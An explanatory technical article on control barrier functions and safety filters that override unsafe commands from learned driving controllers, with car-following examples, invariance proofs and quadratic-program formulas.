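# Zeroing and control barrier functions as safety filters for learned controllers in autonomous vehicles

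## What a safety filter does for a self-driving car

A safety filter is software that sits between a vehicle's controller and its engine, brakes and steering. Many times a second, it checks the command the controller proposes, passes it on if it is harmless, and changes it if it would lead to danger. Engineers want such a filter because the controller is increasingly a neural network, and nobody knows how to prove that a large neural network will behave well in every situation on the road. The filter is much smaller, and it uses a model of the car that people can write down and analyse. One way to build it is with a *control barrier function*, which combines a formula for the car's remaining safety margin with a limit on how fast the car may use it up. In the *zeroing* kind, now the usual one, the formula equals zero exactly at the edge of what counts as safe.

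### State, command and dynamics

Control theory describes a moving car with a state, a command and a rule of motion. The state, written x, collects the numbers that someone would need to predict what happens next: the car's position, speed and heading, and usually something about the vehicles around it. The command, u, is what the controller can set at each instant, such as acceleration and steering angle. The rule of motion, or dynamics, gives the rate of change of the state:

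x' = f(x) + g(x)u

Here f(x) describes how the state drifts when the command is zero, and g(x) describes how strongly each command affects it. The command enters only as a multiplier, never squared or inside a sine. This makes the filter's calculation fast enough to run on a moving car.

The simplest useful case is one car following another in a straight line. Let D be the gap in metres, v the speed of the rear car, v_L the speed of the car in front (constant for now), and u the acceleration of the rear car:

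D' = v_L − v

v' = u

The state is the pair (D, v), f(x) is (v_L − v, 0) and g(x) is (0, 1). *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada, 2014) used the same gap equation, but its command was the force at the wheels, so mass and air drag entered the equation for v. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2017) added the speed of the front car as a third state, which the rear car cannot control. It also covered steering for lane keeping. To fit lane keeping into the form above, it held the forward speed constant and assumed that tyre forces are proportional to slip, which is reasonable in gentle driving but wrong in a skid.

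Suppose the rear car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the front car at 15 m/s, and the gap between them is 40 m. The gap is shrinking by 5 m every second, and a driver or controller has to choose u.

### Why a learned controller comes without a guarantee

In the cars discussed here, a learned controller turns sensor readings into driving commands. The controller is a neural network trained on recorded driving or by trial and error. Its output before any correction is the *nominal command*, u_nom.

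In reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, a designer can make crashes rarer by subtracting a large number from the reward for each one. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) classifies such penalties as "soft constraints", which usually produce a safer controller but give no formal guarantee and allow dangerous commands during training. The guarantee is missing partly because training maximises the average reward. A 1,000-point penalty for a crash that happens once in a million drives lowers that average by a thousandth of a point, which the network may make up for by arriving slightly sooner. A bigger penalty only helps with crashes that occur in training. Krasowski and colleagues add that a hand-written reward may omit some detail that the network then exploits, and that even a correct reward does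 not determine what the network does in situations unlike its training.

Learned driving models can perform worse in places they did not train on. In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) found that 89.6% of the test scenes in NAVSIM, a standard benchmark of recorded city driving, lie within 4 m of a training scene. They retrained three sensor-based driving models with whole districts held back, then compared the old and new versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on. The retrained versions scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower on a 100-point driving score, mainly because they left the road or came close to other objects. A baseline with no sensors, which cannot recognise a place, lost 1.5 points. For one model, DiffusionDrive, the share of scenes with a score of zero rose from 5.4% to 10.6%. Nearly all of its gap came from places that one of the original training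 drives had passed, so the original version scored higher because it had memorised the streets, not because it drove better in general. The size of the measured drop depends on the test. With Pittsburgh removed from training, two models lost about 11 points there, while an earlier study that removed the same city found no drop for a different model on partly re-rendered scenes.

Moving to another country can hurt performance more. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that SparseDrive, another learned driving model, had a collision rate of 0.01% in Boston and 0.51%, 0.45% and 0.10% in three districts of Singapore after training only on Boston data. Traffic in Singapore drives on the left, so this is close to a worst case.

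Both of those tests score planned paths on recorded scenes. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) instead has seven learned models drive in the CARLA simulator, on pairs of routes that differ in one unfamiliar element. Success rates fell by 22.8% on average. The most telling failures came on roads completely blocked by trucks or hay bales, where the car should stop and wait. One model, TransFuser++, correctly detected a vehicle across the road but still planned to continue at full speed. Another, PlanT 2.0, received the exact positions of all objects from the simulator and still did worst. A hand-written expert program with the same information lost under 2%, but its programmers had extended it to handle these scenarios, so its result shows that the routes are solvable but is weak evidence about whether rules work better than learning.

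The important point for a filter designer is that the network gives no sign of these failures. Borquez and Fisac (2026), in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, point out that a network issues commands in unfamiliar situations just as it does in familiar ones. The check therefore has to come from outside the network.

### The safe set and forward invariance

A check needs a definition of safe. For car following, Ames and colleagues took an old driving rule, "half the speedometer": keep a gap in metres of at least half the speed in km/h. With speed in m/s that means D ≥ 1.8v, and it fits into one function:

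h(x) = D − 1.8v

The *safe set* is the set of all states with h(x) ≥ 0. In the example, the car is in the safe set because h is 40 − 36 = 4 m. If the car holds its speed, h reaches zero in 0.8 seconds, or in a little under 0.6 seconds if the network outputs an acceleration of 1 m/s² instead.

Engineers therefore want *forward invariance*, which means that a system that starts in the set never leaves it. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) defines safety this way. The definition is useful because it replaces a question about the whole future, which no computer can check moment by moment, with a question about whether the car can cross the edge of a set.

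Some sets of acceptable states cannot be made invariant. If the same car is travelling at the same 20 m/s, 40 m behind a stationary vehicle, it still satisfies the rule, with h at 4 m. But a car that brakes at no more than a quarter of g (2.45 m/s², the comfort limit in the 2017 paper) needs about 82 m to stop. An emergency stop on dry asphalt is far shorter, but the same problem arises at higher speed or on ice. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) uses "safe set" only for states from which the car can stay out of trouble indefinitely, and "constraint set" for states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. Papers on barrier functions tend to call the set where h(x) ≥ 0 the safe set, even before anyone has shown that the car can stay in it. This looser usage is more common and applies here too, but a good deal of the difficulty comes from states that satisfy the constraint but from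 which the car cannot stay safe.

### Inside the filter

Safety filters developed largely separately in several research communities, but Hsu and colleagues found the same three parts in all of them. A *monitor* checks whether the proposed command is safe. A *fallback* is a way of driving that puts safety before everything else, such as full braking in the lane. An *intervention rule* determines what to send to the actuators when the proposed command fails the check. Some monitors evaluate a formula, such as a barrier function, while others simulate the next few seconds and check for a collision. In a barrier-function filter, the fallback is implicit. It is whichever allowed command makes the barrier function h rise fastest, which in car following means the hardest permitted braking.

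The safety argument proceeds step by step. Suppose the car starts in a state where the monitor accepts the fallback. The network proposes a command, and the car carries it out if the monitor accepts it. If the monitor rejects it, the intervention rule picks a command that the monitor accepts, and at least one exists because the fallback is accepted. Acceptance means that the fallback would still keep the car safe from the state the command leads to, so the argument repeats at the next step. Borquez and Fisac spell out a condition that the original theorem leaves implicit: the monitor must also accept the fallback in the new state. Otherwise, an overly conservative monitor could eventually reject every command, including the fallback.

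Hsu and colleagues state this result for every possible controller, even one with random weights, so a team can retrain the network without redoing the proof. The filter only keeps the fallback possible, and the fallback may never run.

A filter can satisfy the theorem and still make the car useless, for example by never letting it leave its parking space. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype vehicles that gave up on merging into moderately busy highway traffic and took the off-ramp instead. The ideal filter would override only those commands that take the car out of the largest set of states from which it can be kept safe. The standard method can compute that set for only about six state variables in practice, because the computation it requires grows exponentially with each added variable. Engineers use barrier functions to define a smaller set that they can write down explicitly.

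A safety filter can intervene in three ways, which Krasowski and colleagues call masking, replacement and projection. Suppose the car is 40 m behind the one travelling at 15 m/s, and the monitor accepts only accelerations of −0.6 m/s² or lower, with braking limited to −2.45 m/s². The network proposes +1 m/s².

- Masking removes the unsafe commands before the network chooses, so it has to pick something between −2.45 and −0.6.
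- Replacement throws the +1 away and substitutes a command approved in advance, say full braking at −2.45. A filter that works like this is a *shield*.
- Projection moves the +1 to the nearest safe value, −0.6.

A shield is the simplest filter to build, and Krasowski and colleagues regard a failsafe controller as the only feasible choice when there is no time to compute the full range of safe commands. But if the network keeps trying to leave the safe set, the shield alternates at the edge between braking fully and returning control, and the passengers feel it. Projection changes the command only as much as safety requires, which is why barrier-function filters mostly use it, but it needs a calculation at every step and a sensible definition of the "nearest" safe command when commands include both steering and braking. In experiments on a balancing pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, Krasowski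 and colleagues found that all three forms kept the system safe and that replacement gave the best average performance across five learning algorithms. Neither task involves traffic, so the ranking may not hold for cars.

### Where the idea came from

In the 1940s Nagumo proved that a set of the form h(x) ≥ 0 is forward invariant exactly when h is not decreasing anywhere on the set's edge, provided the slope of h is nonzero there. In the 2000s Prajna and others arrived at much the same condition, which they called a *barrier certificate*, while looking for ways to verify systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching. These results apply to systems without a control input. In 2007 Wieland and Allgöwer introduced the first control barrier function, which requires that some command always exist that keeps h from decreasing. This is far too strict for driving. The 2017 simulations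 by Ames and colleagues begin with a car at 18 m/s, 150 m behind one at 10 m/s, and a rule that h may never decrease would make it brake at once at about 4.4 m/s², even with well over 100 m to spare. The 2014 cruise-control paper relaxed the condition, so that the car may use up margin freely while it has plenty and more and more slowly as it runs out. Its barrier function grew to infinity at the edge of the set. The 2017 paper added the zeroing kind, partly because infinite values are awkward to handle on an embedded computer, and extended the work to lane keeping.

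### The form of the guarantee

Every guarantee in this field depends on assumptions about the model, the sensing bounds and the starting state. If they hold, the car stays in the safe set or, in some versions, stays there with at least a given probability. Hsu and colleagues cite this conditionality in reply to the complaint that safety proofs seek an impossible absolute safety. A proof shows that one class of accident cannot happen under specified conditions, which make up the filter's *operational design domain*. Outside that domain, the filter still corrects commands, but the guarantee no longer applies. In Borquez and Fisac's race-car simulation, one filter setting that had prevented every crash allowed ten in 60 laps once the track was more slippery than its model assumed.

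So the value of a filter depends on how well its assumptions hold on a real road. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists fresh state estimates with justified error bounds, corrective actions the machine can really perform, and a fallback for when the optimisation fails. For a car with a barrier-function filter the full list is somewhat longer:

- The car is already in the safe set when the filter takes over.
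- The function h describes the danger that matters. The headway rule has no term for a cyclist coming from the side, and if h is itself a neural network, somebody has to check it.
- At every state in the set, the real brakes and steering can deliver a command that the filter accepts.
- The measured gap and speeds are recent, and they differ from the true ones by no more than a stated amount.
- Other road users stay within the behaviour that the model allows them, for instance a limit on how hard the car in front can brake.
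- Mass, tyre grip and the response of the actuators lie in the range for which the proof was done.
- The computer finishes each calculation in time, and the car remains safe between one command and the next.

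## Defining safety with zeroing and control barrier functions

Forward invariance is a requirement on the car's whole future, but a safety filter has to decide what to do at each moment. Control theorists therefore enforce it through a condition on h', the rate at which the safety margin h changes as the car moves. The details of that condition determine how early the filter intervenes, what happens after a small error, and which proofs hold.

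Suppose first that the controller is already built into the system, so that the state moves by the rule x' = f(x). By the chain rule, h' is the gradient of h (its slope in each state variable) multiplied by f(x). Papers write this as L_f h(x), the *Lie derivative* of h along f. In the car-following example the gradient of h = D − 1.8v is (1, −1.8), which gives

h' = (v_L − v) − 1.8u

Ames and colleagues (2017) write C for the safe set, where h(x) ≥ 0, ∂C for its boundary, where h(x) = 0, and Int(C) for its interior, where h(x) > 0. When a car travels at 20 m/s behind another travelling at 15 m/s, h' is −5 − 1.8u metres per second.

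### Nagumo's condition at the edge

In this notation, Nagumo's condition for forward invariance is h' ≥ 0 at every state where h = 0. His 1942 paper, translated into English in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions* (Menner and Lavretsky, 2024), is about confining the solution curves of a differential equation to a region. Its most general criterion does not use h. It requires that, from any point of the region and for arbitrarily short times, the velocity f would carry the state almost exactly to another point of the region. This ensures that at least one solution stays inside the region. For every solution to stay inside, f must also not change too abruptly.

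The version with h also assumes that the gradient of h is nonzero wherever h = 0, which makes 0 a *regular value* of h. In *Characterizing Safety*, Konda, Ames and Coogan (2019) show why this is needed, using the example x' = −1 and h(x) = x³. The safe set is x ≥ 0, and the state moves out of it at constant speed. But Nagumo's inequality still holds at the edge, because h is flat there and h' = −3x² is zero at x = 0. The headway function meets the assumption, since its gradient is (1, −1.8) everywhere.

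The edge condition has a practical flaw when used in a filter, because it does not limit the command inside the set. The network could accelerate the vehicle until h reached zero, and then the filter would suddenly have to command braking of 2.78 m/s². Konda and colleagues note that a controller built this way may change its command abruptly at the edge and perform poorly under sensor noise and model errors.

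### Why h' ≥ 0 everywhere is too strict

Requiring h' ≥ 0 at every state, as the older barrier certificates did, avoids the jump but also makes every smaller set h(x) ≥ c invariant. The rule would therefore make a car brake even when it has well over 100 m to spare.

Choosing a better h does not always fix this. Lyu, Hong and colleagues (2025) prove in *Safety Margins of Inverse Optimal ISSf Controllers* that the system x' = −x with safe set x ≥ 0 has no certificate of the older kind. The system is safe because the state moves towards zero and never passes it. But any smooth h that describes this set is zero at x = 0 and positive to the right of it, so h must slope upwards somewhere close to the edge. There the state moves left, so h falls and the rule h' ≥ 0 fails.

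### The zeroing condition

The remedy is to make the rate at which h may fall depend on its current value. Ames and colleagues express this dependence with an *extended class K function*, which is a continuous, strictly increasing function α on an interval (−b, a) around zero with α(0) = 0. (A plain class K function has the same properties but is defined only for nonnegative arguments.) Examples are α(r) = γr and α(r) = γr³ with γ > 0.

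Their definition then reads as follows. A continuously differentiable function h is a *zeroing barrier function* for C if there are an extended class K function α and a set D containing C such that

L_f h(x) ≥ −α(h(x)) for all x in D

Here α(h) is the fastest rate at which the margin h may shrink. It is large far inside the set and zero at the edge, where the condition reduces to Nagumo's. The invariance proof in the 2017 paper follows directly, since h' ≥ −α(0) = 0 on ∂C and C is therefore forward invariant by Nagumo's theorem. The system x' = −x, which failed the older rule, satisfies the new one with h = x and α(r) = r, because h' = −x = −h.

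Most practical filters use the linear case, h' ≥ −γh, where γ is the decay rate. It has a direct proof that does not rely on Nagumo:

1. Define w(t) = h(x(t))·e^(γt), the margin multiplied by a growing exponential.
2. By the product rule, w' = (h' + γh)·e^(γt).
3. The condition makes the bracket nonnegative, and the exponential is positive, so w' ≥ 0 and w never decreases.
4. Hence w(t) ≥ w(0) = h(x(0)), and dividing by e^(γt) gives h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−γt).

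If h starts positive, it stays positive for as long as the motion continues. With γ = 1 per second and a starting margin of 4 m, the car has at least 1.47 m left after one second and 0.20 m after three. The margin is larger if the car brakes more than the rule requires.

For a nonlinear α, the same idea works by comparing h with the solution w of the scalar equation w' = −α(w). If both start from the same value, h(t) never falls below w(t). Konda and colleagues base their whole theory on this comparison, which lets them drop the assumption about the gradient. In exchange, they impose conditions on α and require the inequality to hold outside C as well.

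### Barriers that go to infinity

The function in the 2014 cruise-control paper worked the other way round. A *reciprocal barrier function* B exists only in the interior of C and grows without limit towards the edge. In the 2017 definition, B is continuously differentiable and comes with three class K functions such that, for all x in Int(C),

1/α₁(h(x)) ≤ B(x) ≤ 1/α₂(h(x)) and L_f B(x) ≤ α₃(h(x))

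The first pair of inequalities makes B behave like the reciprocal of the margin h, so h stays positive as long as B stays finite. The last inequality lets B grow quickly far from the edge, but more and more slowly close to it.

The reciprocal condition B' ≤ γ/B, with B = 1/h, is equivalent to a zeroing condition with a cubic α. Since B' = −h'/h², it can be rewritten as h' ≥ −γh³. Solving the comparison equation gives h(t) ≥ 1/√(2γt + 1/h(0)²), so h also never reaches zero under this condition. The next table gives the highest acceleration that each rule permits at 20 m/s behind a car at 15 m/s, for different margins with γ = 1.

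| Margin h | Older rule, h' ≥ 0 | Zeroing, h' ≥ −h | Reciprocal, B = 1/h |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 m | −2.78 m/s² | +2.78 m/s² | no practical limit |
| 4 m | −2.78 m/s² | −0.56 m/s² | no practical limit |
| 1 m | −2.78 m/s² | −2.22 m/s² | −2.22 m/s² |
| 0.5 m | −2.78 m/s² | −2.50 m/s² | −2.71 m/s² |
| 0 m | −2.78 m/s² | −2.78 m/s² | B has no value |
| −2 m | −2.78 m/s² | −3.89 m/s² | B has no value |

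The late and sudden braking in the last column comes from the cubic, and a designer could choose a gentler α₃. The missing values in the bottom rows are harder to avoid, because an on-board program that evaluates 1/h divides by zero at the edge. The program also becomes very sensitive to measurement error well before the edge. At a margin of 1 cm, B is 100, and an error of one millimetre can raise it to 111, while the same error changes the zeroing function by only one millimetre. *Enhancing Robustness of Control Barrier Function* (2025) notes that the zeroing kind keeps the whole of C invariant, while the reciprocal kind keeps only its interior invariant. This difference hardly matters for a car, because no sensor can distinguish a margin of zero from one of a tenth of a millimetre.

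Reciprocal barriers are still useful for some problems. In *Scaling-Based Reciprocal Control Barrier Functions for Nonholonomic Mobile Robots*, Han and Wang (2026) consider a wheeled robot that is controlled through its acceleration and must keep a minimum distance from an obstacle, so the command does not appear in h'. A common fix is to subtract a speed-dependent term from h, but this shrinks the certified region. Han and Wang instead put a bounded, speed-dependent factor in the numerator of B, so that the command appears in B' and the barrier still covers every position outside the obstacle. Their proof assumes unlimited commands, and they recommend other constructions when limited actuators or robustness are the main concern, which is usually the case for road vehicles.

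In 2014, Ames and colleagues used "barrier function" for the kind that goes to infinity, and in 2017 they added "reciprocal" to distinguish it from the newer zeroing kind. By their 2019 overview, Ames and colleagues preferred the zeroing kind for most purposes because it has well-defined values outside C, and they called it simply a "control barrier function". Recent papers such as *Constant-Sum High-Order Barrier Functions for Safety Between Parallel Boundaries* (2025) use the same name. The word "zeroing" now appears mostly in comparisons of the two kinds, such as Han and Wang's.

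### Returning after a small violation

In exact mathematics, a car that starts in C never leaves it. A real car will sometimes end up outside C, where h is negative, for instance because a van cuts in or the radar corrects an earlier reading. Suppose the margin is −2 m, which at 20 m/s means a gap of 34 m instead of the required 36 m. Since α is negative for negative arguments, the condition becomes h' ≥ +2 m/s, so h has to rise, whereas the older rule only requires the shortfall to stop growing. The four-step proof does not depend on the sign of h(0), so it still applies and gives h(t) ≥ −2e^(−t). The shortfall is therefore at most 0.74 m after one second and 0.10 m after three.

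*Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2015) proved this in general. The paper defines a function V that is zero inside C and −h outside, so V measures the violation. Outside C, V' = −h' ≤ α(h) < 0. V is therefore a *Lyapunov function*, the standard tool for proving that a system settles somewhere. Such a function is positive away from the target and falls until the state gets there. So C is *asymptotically stable*, which means that states that start close to C stay close and approach it over time. The result needs the inequality to hold on an open set D around C, and either a bounded C or solutions that exist for all time. The paper also shows that under a small persistent disturbance the state approaches a slightly enlarged set instead.

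Some safe systems lack this attraction. Konda and colleagues give the example x' = x with safe set x ≥ 0. A state that starts in the set stays there, but one that starts at −0.01 diverges to minus infinity. The function h = x is a zeroing barrier function for this system when D equals C, but none exists for any larger D. Lyu and colleagues state that a system has a zeroing barrier function on an open set around C if and only if it is safe on C and C attracts nearby states.

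How useful it is to return to the safe set depends on what h = 0 represents. If it marks a 36 m headway, falling short by 2 m is harmless and the recovery is valuable. If h is the distance between the bumpers, a negative value means the vehicles have already collided.

### Adding the command

A filter works on a system that still has a free input, x' = f(x) + g(x)u, where u comes from a set U of allowed commands. The rate of change of h splits into a part that the filter cannot influence and a part that it can:

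h' = L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u

L_g h(x) is the gradient of h multiplied by g(x). In car following L_f h is v_L − v and L_g h is −1.8, so each extra 1 m/s² of acceleration costs the margin 1.8 m per second. Ames and colleagues call h a *zeroing control barrier function* on D if there is an extended class K function α such that

sup over u in U of [L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u + α(h(x))] ≥ 0 for all x in D

The supremum, "sup", is the least upper bound of the bracket over all allowed commands. If U is closed and bounded, as with real actuators, some command attains this bound, so at every state in D at least one command satisfies the zeroing condition. A function that describes C is a *candidate*, and it is a valid control barrier function (CBF) only if this inequality holds throughout D.

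The definition leads directly to the set of permitted commands at a state:

K(x) = {u in U : L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0}

In the running example, with h = 4 m and γ = 1, this condition becomes −5 − 1.8u + 4 ≥ 0, or u ≤ −0.56 m/s². The earlier comparison of masking, replacement and projection used this value, rounded to −0.6. With two commands, such as acceleration and steering, the condition permits every pair on one side of a straight line in the plane of commands. The filter can then find the permitted pair closest to the network's by solving a small quadratic program (QP).

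The main theorem is that if h is a valid CBF on D, any Lipschitz continuous controller whose commands are always in K(x) keeps C forward invariant. *Lipschitz continuous* means that a small change in the state changes the command by at most a fixed multiple of that change. Once the controller is fixed, the system has no free input and h satisfies h' ≥ −α(h), so the earlier argument proves the theorem.

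Xu and colleagues note that if U contains every real number and L_g h is never zero, every candidate is valid, because a large enough command can always outweigh the other terms. The headway function has L_g h = −1.8 at every state, so it is valid when commands are unbounded. Real brakes have a limit, so this argument does not apply to them.

### What the theorem requires

The function h must be continuously differentiable, or h' may not exist. A safety rule stated as "the smaller of two distances" has a kink where the two are equal, so it needs smoothing or a theorem that covers nonsmooth functions.

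The boundary of C must be regular, as described above. The 2017 paper did not list this assumption, although its proof uses Nagumo's theorem, which requires it. The 2019 overview added it. The omission matters even for the zeroing condition. In the example x' = −1 with h = x³, the function α(r) = 3r^(2/3) (with its sign reversed for negative r) is extended class K, and h' = −α(h) holds throughout C, yet the state still leaves C. The linear rule rules out this example, since −3x² ≥ −γx³ fails as soon as x drops below 3/γ. The curved α allows it because its slope is infinite at zero. Xu and colleagues had required a Lipschitz α in 2015, which excludes that function.

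A Lipschitz controller guarantees a unique solution for some time, but not forever. In the model x' = x² with x(0) = 1, the state goes to infinity after one second, while h = x stays positive throughout. Ames and colleagues therefore guarantee safety only for as long as the solution exists. Even with a valid CBF, a Lipschitz controller may not exist. *Converse Theorems for Certificates of Safety and Stability* (Mestres and Cortés, 2024) constructs a system with a valid CBF in which the permitted commands form two separate regions, so any controller has to jump from one to the other as the state moves. That system's dynamics contain u². When the command enters linearly, K(x) cannot split like this unless U itself has gaps, but the smallest permitted command can still grow without bound near some states. A shield that switches abruptly from the network to full braking is not Lipschitz, so its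 safety depends on the step-by-step argument about fallbacks instead.

Finally, f and g must be exact. Suppose the filter commands −0.56 m/s² but worn brakes deliver only 80% of that. The margin then shrinks at 4.2 m/s, although the rule allows only 4 m/s. The filter computes h' from its model, so that calculation alone can't detect the error. Designers add a reserve for bounded errors of this kind.

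### When a safe set has a barrier function

A barrier function implies safety, and Ames and colleagues show that the converse holds for sets that are *compact*, meaning closed and bounded. If such a set C is forward invariant, then h is a zeroing barrier function on C. Without this result, engineers might discard safe sets because they lacked a certificate.

For each r ≥ 0, the proof defines α(r) as the largest value of −h', the rate at which h falls, over all states whose margin h lies between 0 and r. This value is finite by compactness. Increasing r includes more states, so α(r) cannot decrease. Nagumo's theorem gives h' ≥ 0 on the edge of C, where h = 0, so α(0) ≤ 0. One can then raise α slightly to make it strictly increasing with α(0) = 0. The resulting function satisfies h' ≥ −α(h) everywhere in C.

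The version with control inputs is more useful. According to the 2019 overview, if any controller can keep a compact set with a regular boundary invariant, the function that describes the set is a valid CBF on it. The hard part of the design is therefore finding a set that the car can stay in. However, the proof shows only that some suitable α exists, and it may not be linear or convenient.

Without compactness the converse breaks down, as the 2017 paper demonstrates with this system:

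x₁' = −x₂/2

x₂' = 1 − x₁³

with h = x₂ − x₁²

The safe set C is the unbounded region on or above a parabola. Differentiating h gives h' = x₂' − 2x₁x₁' = 1 − x₁³ + x₁x₂, which simplifies to h' = x₁h + 1 because h = x₂ − x₁². On the boundary, h = 0 and h' = 1, so the state moves inwards everywhere and C is invariant. The states with a margin of h = 1 form another parabola, along which h' = x₁ + 1, so h can decrease arbitrarily fast when x₁ is very negative. A zeroing condition would need a single number α(1) to bound the rate of decrease at all these states. No such number exists, so this h cannot certify that C is safe, even though it is.

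Sometimes a different function for the same safe set is a valid CBF. Mestres and Cortés study x' = xy + 1, y' = −y + u with the safe set x ≥ 0. The obvious choice h = x fails as before, because xy + 1 has no lower bound at a fixed x > 0. But e^y·x always has the same sign as x, and its rate of change with u = 0 is e^y, which is always positive, so it is a valid CBF. They also prove that a CBF exists for a large class of unbounded sets, including those where the dynamics, h and a safe controller are all polynomials.

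The car-following set is also unbounded, because its definition sets no upper limit on the gap or the speed. The same difficulty appears when braking is limited. At a fixed margin of 4 m, a faster car has a larger gap but also closes it faster, and above some speed no allowed braking satisfies the condition. Restricting D to speeds below a stated maximum excludes arbitrarily high speeds, but the brakes may still be too weak at speeds a car can reach.

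### The same condition in steps

A computer issues commands at intervals, and many filters, especially those that plan several steps ahead, use a model that jumps from one state to the next: x_next = f_d(x, u). For such a model, h is a *discrete-time control barrier function* if at every state in C some allowed command satisfies

h(x_next) ≥ (1 − λ)·h(x), with 0 < λ ≤ 1

λ is the fraction of the margin that the car may use up in one step. *Safety-Critical Model Predictive Control with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Function* (2020) and *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) use this form but write the fraction as γ. The fraction has no unit, whereas the continuous γ is a rate per second. A continuous rate of 1 per second corresponds to λ ≈ 0.095 at ten steps per second.

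Invariance follows from applying the condition k times, which gives h(x_k) ≥ (1 − λ)^k·h(x_0), so h is never negative if h(x_0) is not. The condition contains no derivative, so h may have kinks, the boundary of C need not be regular, and the controller may be discontinuous. If the condition also holds outside C and λ is below 1, a negative margin shrinks towards zero in the same way. *Shield Model Predictive Path Integral* (2023) presents this property as the counterpart of attraction in continuous time. However, the command enters the condition through h(f_d(x, u)), where it may no longer appear linearly, and the inequality covers only the instants at which the steps end.

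A nonlinear version replaces λh with α(h). *Koopman-Based Linear MPC for Safe Control using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) requires α(r) < r for positive r, a restriction that does not apply in continuous time. In discrete time, h can fall by as much as α(h) in one step, so if α(h) were larger than h, the state could leave the safe set.

In the running example with steps of 0.1 s, the next margin is 3.5 − 0.185u metres. With λ = 0.1, that margin must be at least 3.6 m, so the highest permitted acceleration is −0.54 m/s², close to the continuous answer. With λ = 1, the largest value, the next margin only has to be nonnegative. The car may hold its speed for eight steps, until h is zero. On the ninth, it must suddenly brake at 2.7 m/s², above the comfort limit of 2.45 m/s².

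## Computing the override of an unsafe command

When the network proposes a command that the barrier condition forbids, a projecting filter finds the nearest permitted one by solving a quadratic program:

minimise ½‖u − u_nom‖²

subject to L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

The double bars denote length, so the objective grows with the square of the change to the nominal command. The state x stays fixed during the calculation, so L_f h, L_g h and α(h) are constants and the constraint is linear in u.

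### The formula for one constraint

With a single constraint and no limits on u, a short formula replaces the solver. Let η be the amount by which the nominal command satisfies the condition:

η = L_f h + L_g h u_nom + α(h)

1. If η ≥ 0, the nominal command is permitted, and the filter passes it on.
2. If η < 0, the nearest permitted command lies on the line (or plane) where the constraint holds with equality. The shortest way there is perpendicular to it, along L_g h, so u = u_nom + s(L_g h)ᵀ for some number s. The ᵀ only turns the row of numbers into a column.
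3. Inserting this u into the constraint gives η + s‖L_g h‖² = 0, so s = −η/‖L_g h‖².

Both cases fit into one line:

u = u_nom + max(0, −η)·(L_g h)ᵀ/‖L_g h‖²

The formula divides by zero where L_g h = 0, but no command affects h' at such a state. If h is a valid CBF, η cannot be negative there, so the command needs no correction.

In the running example L_f h = −5, L_g h = −1.8 and, with γ = 1, α(h) = 4. For a neural command of +1 m/s², η = −5 − 1.8 + 4 = −2.8. The correction is −2.8/1.8 = −1.56, and the car receives −0.56 m/s². With only one command, the filter amounts to taking the smaller of two numbers:

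u = min(u_nom, (γh + v_L − v)/1.8)

A complete control cycle then looks like this:

1. Estimate the gap and both speeds from the sensors.
2. Read the network's command u_nom.
3. Compute h, L_f h and L_g h from the vehicle model.
4. Compute η.
5. Send u_nom if η ≥ 0, and the corrected command otherwise.
6. Hold that command until the next cycle.

Computing the override takes very little time. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) reports running a filter's quadratic program on an electric motor drive in at most 28 microseconds.

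Acceleration and steering have different units, so a designer who filters both has to define the "nearest" safe command by setting weights in the objective function. A high weight on steering changes makes the filter brake where it might otherwise swerve.

### How the decay rate sets the moment of braking

The decay rate γ determines how early the filter acts. The next table compares three values of γ for a car travelling at 20 m/s behind another at 15 m/s. The last two columns assume that the following car approaches from far behind and that the network always commands it to hold its current speed.

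| γ (per second) | Acceleration limit at a 40 m gap | Gap at which braking starts | Hardest braking afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | −2.33 m/s² | 61 m | 0.56 m/s² |
| 1 | −0.56 m/s² | 41 m | 1.33 m/s² |
| 5 | +8.33 m/s² (no intervention) | 37 m | 2.11 m/s² |

A low γ produces early, gentle braking. The −2.33 in the first row applies only after a sudden change, such as another car cutting in, because a car with that filter would normally have started to brake at 61 m and would be going slower than 20 m/s by 40 m. With γ = 5, the filter allows the network's +1 m/s² at 40 m and brakes almost four times as hard later. As γ grows further, the behaviour approaches that of the edge condition, which brakes suddenly at h = 0.

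Wabersich and colleagues regard this adjustability as an advantage of barrier functions over filters that use only the safe set, because those typically intervene only at its edge. The drawback of a low γ is a large gap, which other drivers are more likely to move into.

### Several constraints at once

A car has to keep its distance, stay in its lane and respect its actuator limits at the same time. Each requirement adds one linear inequality to the QP. With acceleration and steering as commands, the permitted region has straight edges, and the permitted command nearest to an unsafe one lies on an edge or at a corner. The region can also be empty, because safety and actuator constraints may conflict, as Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) note in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*.

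Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation*, derive a formula for any number of constraints. It starts from a guess about which constraints are *active*, meaning they hold with equality at the solution. Solving those equalities gives a candidate command and, for each active constraint, a multiplier that measures how strongly it pushes the command away from u_nom. The guess is right if no multiplier is negative and every other constraint holds, according to the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the standard test for an optimum. Trying every guess is impractical with many constraints, since ten allow 1,024 combinations. The program therefore reuses the last correct guess and calls a solver only when the test fails. Avoiding the solver matters in aircraft, where engineers would have to certify it for every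 flight scenario, and in simulated training, which needs millions of filtered commands.

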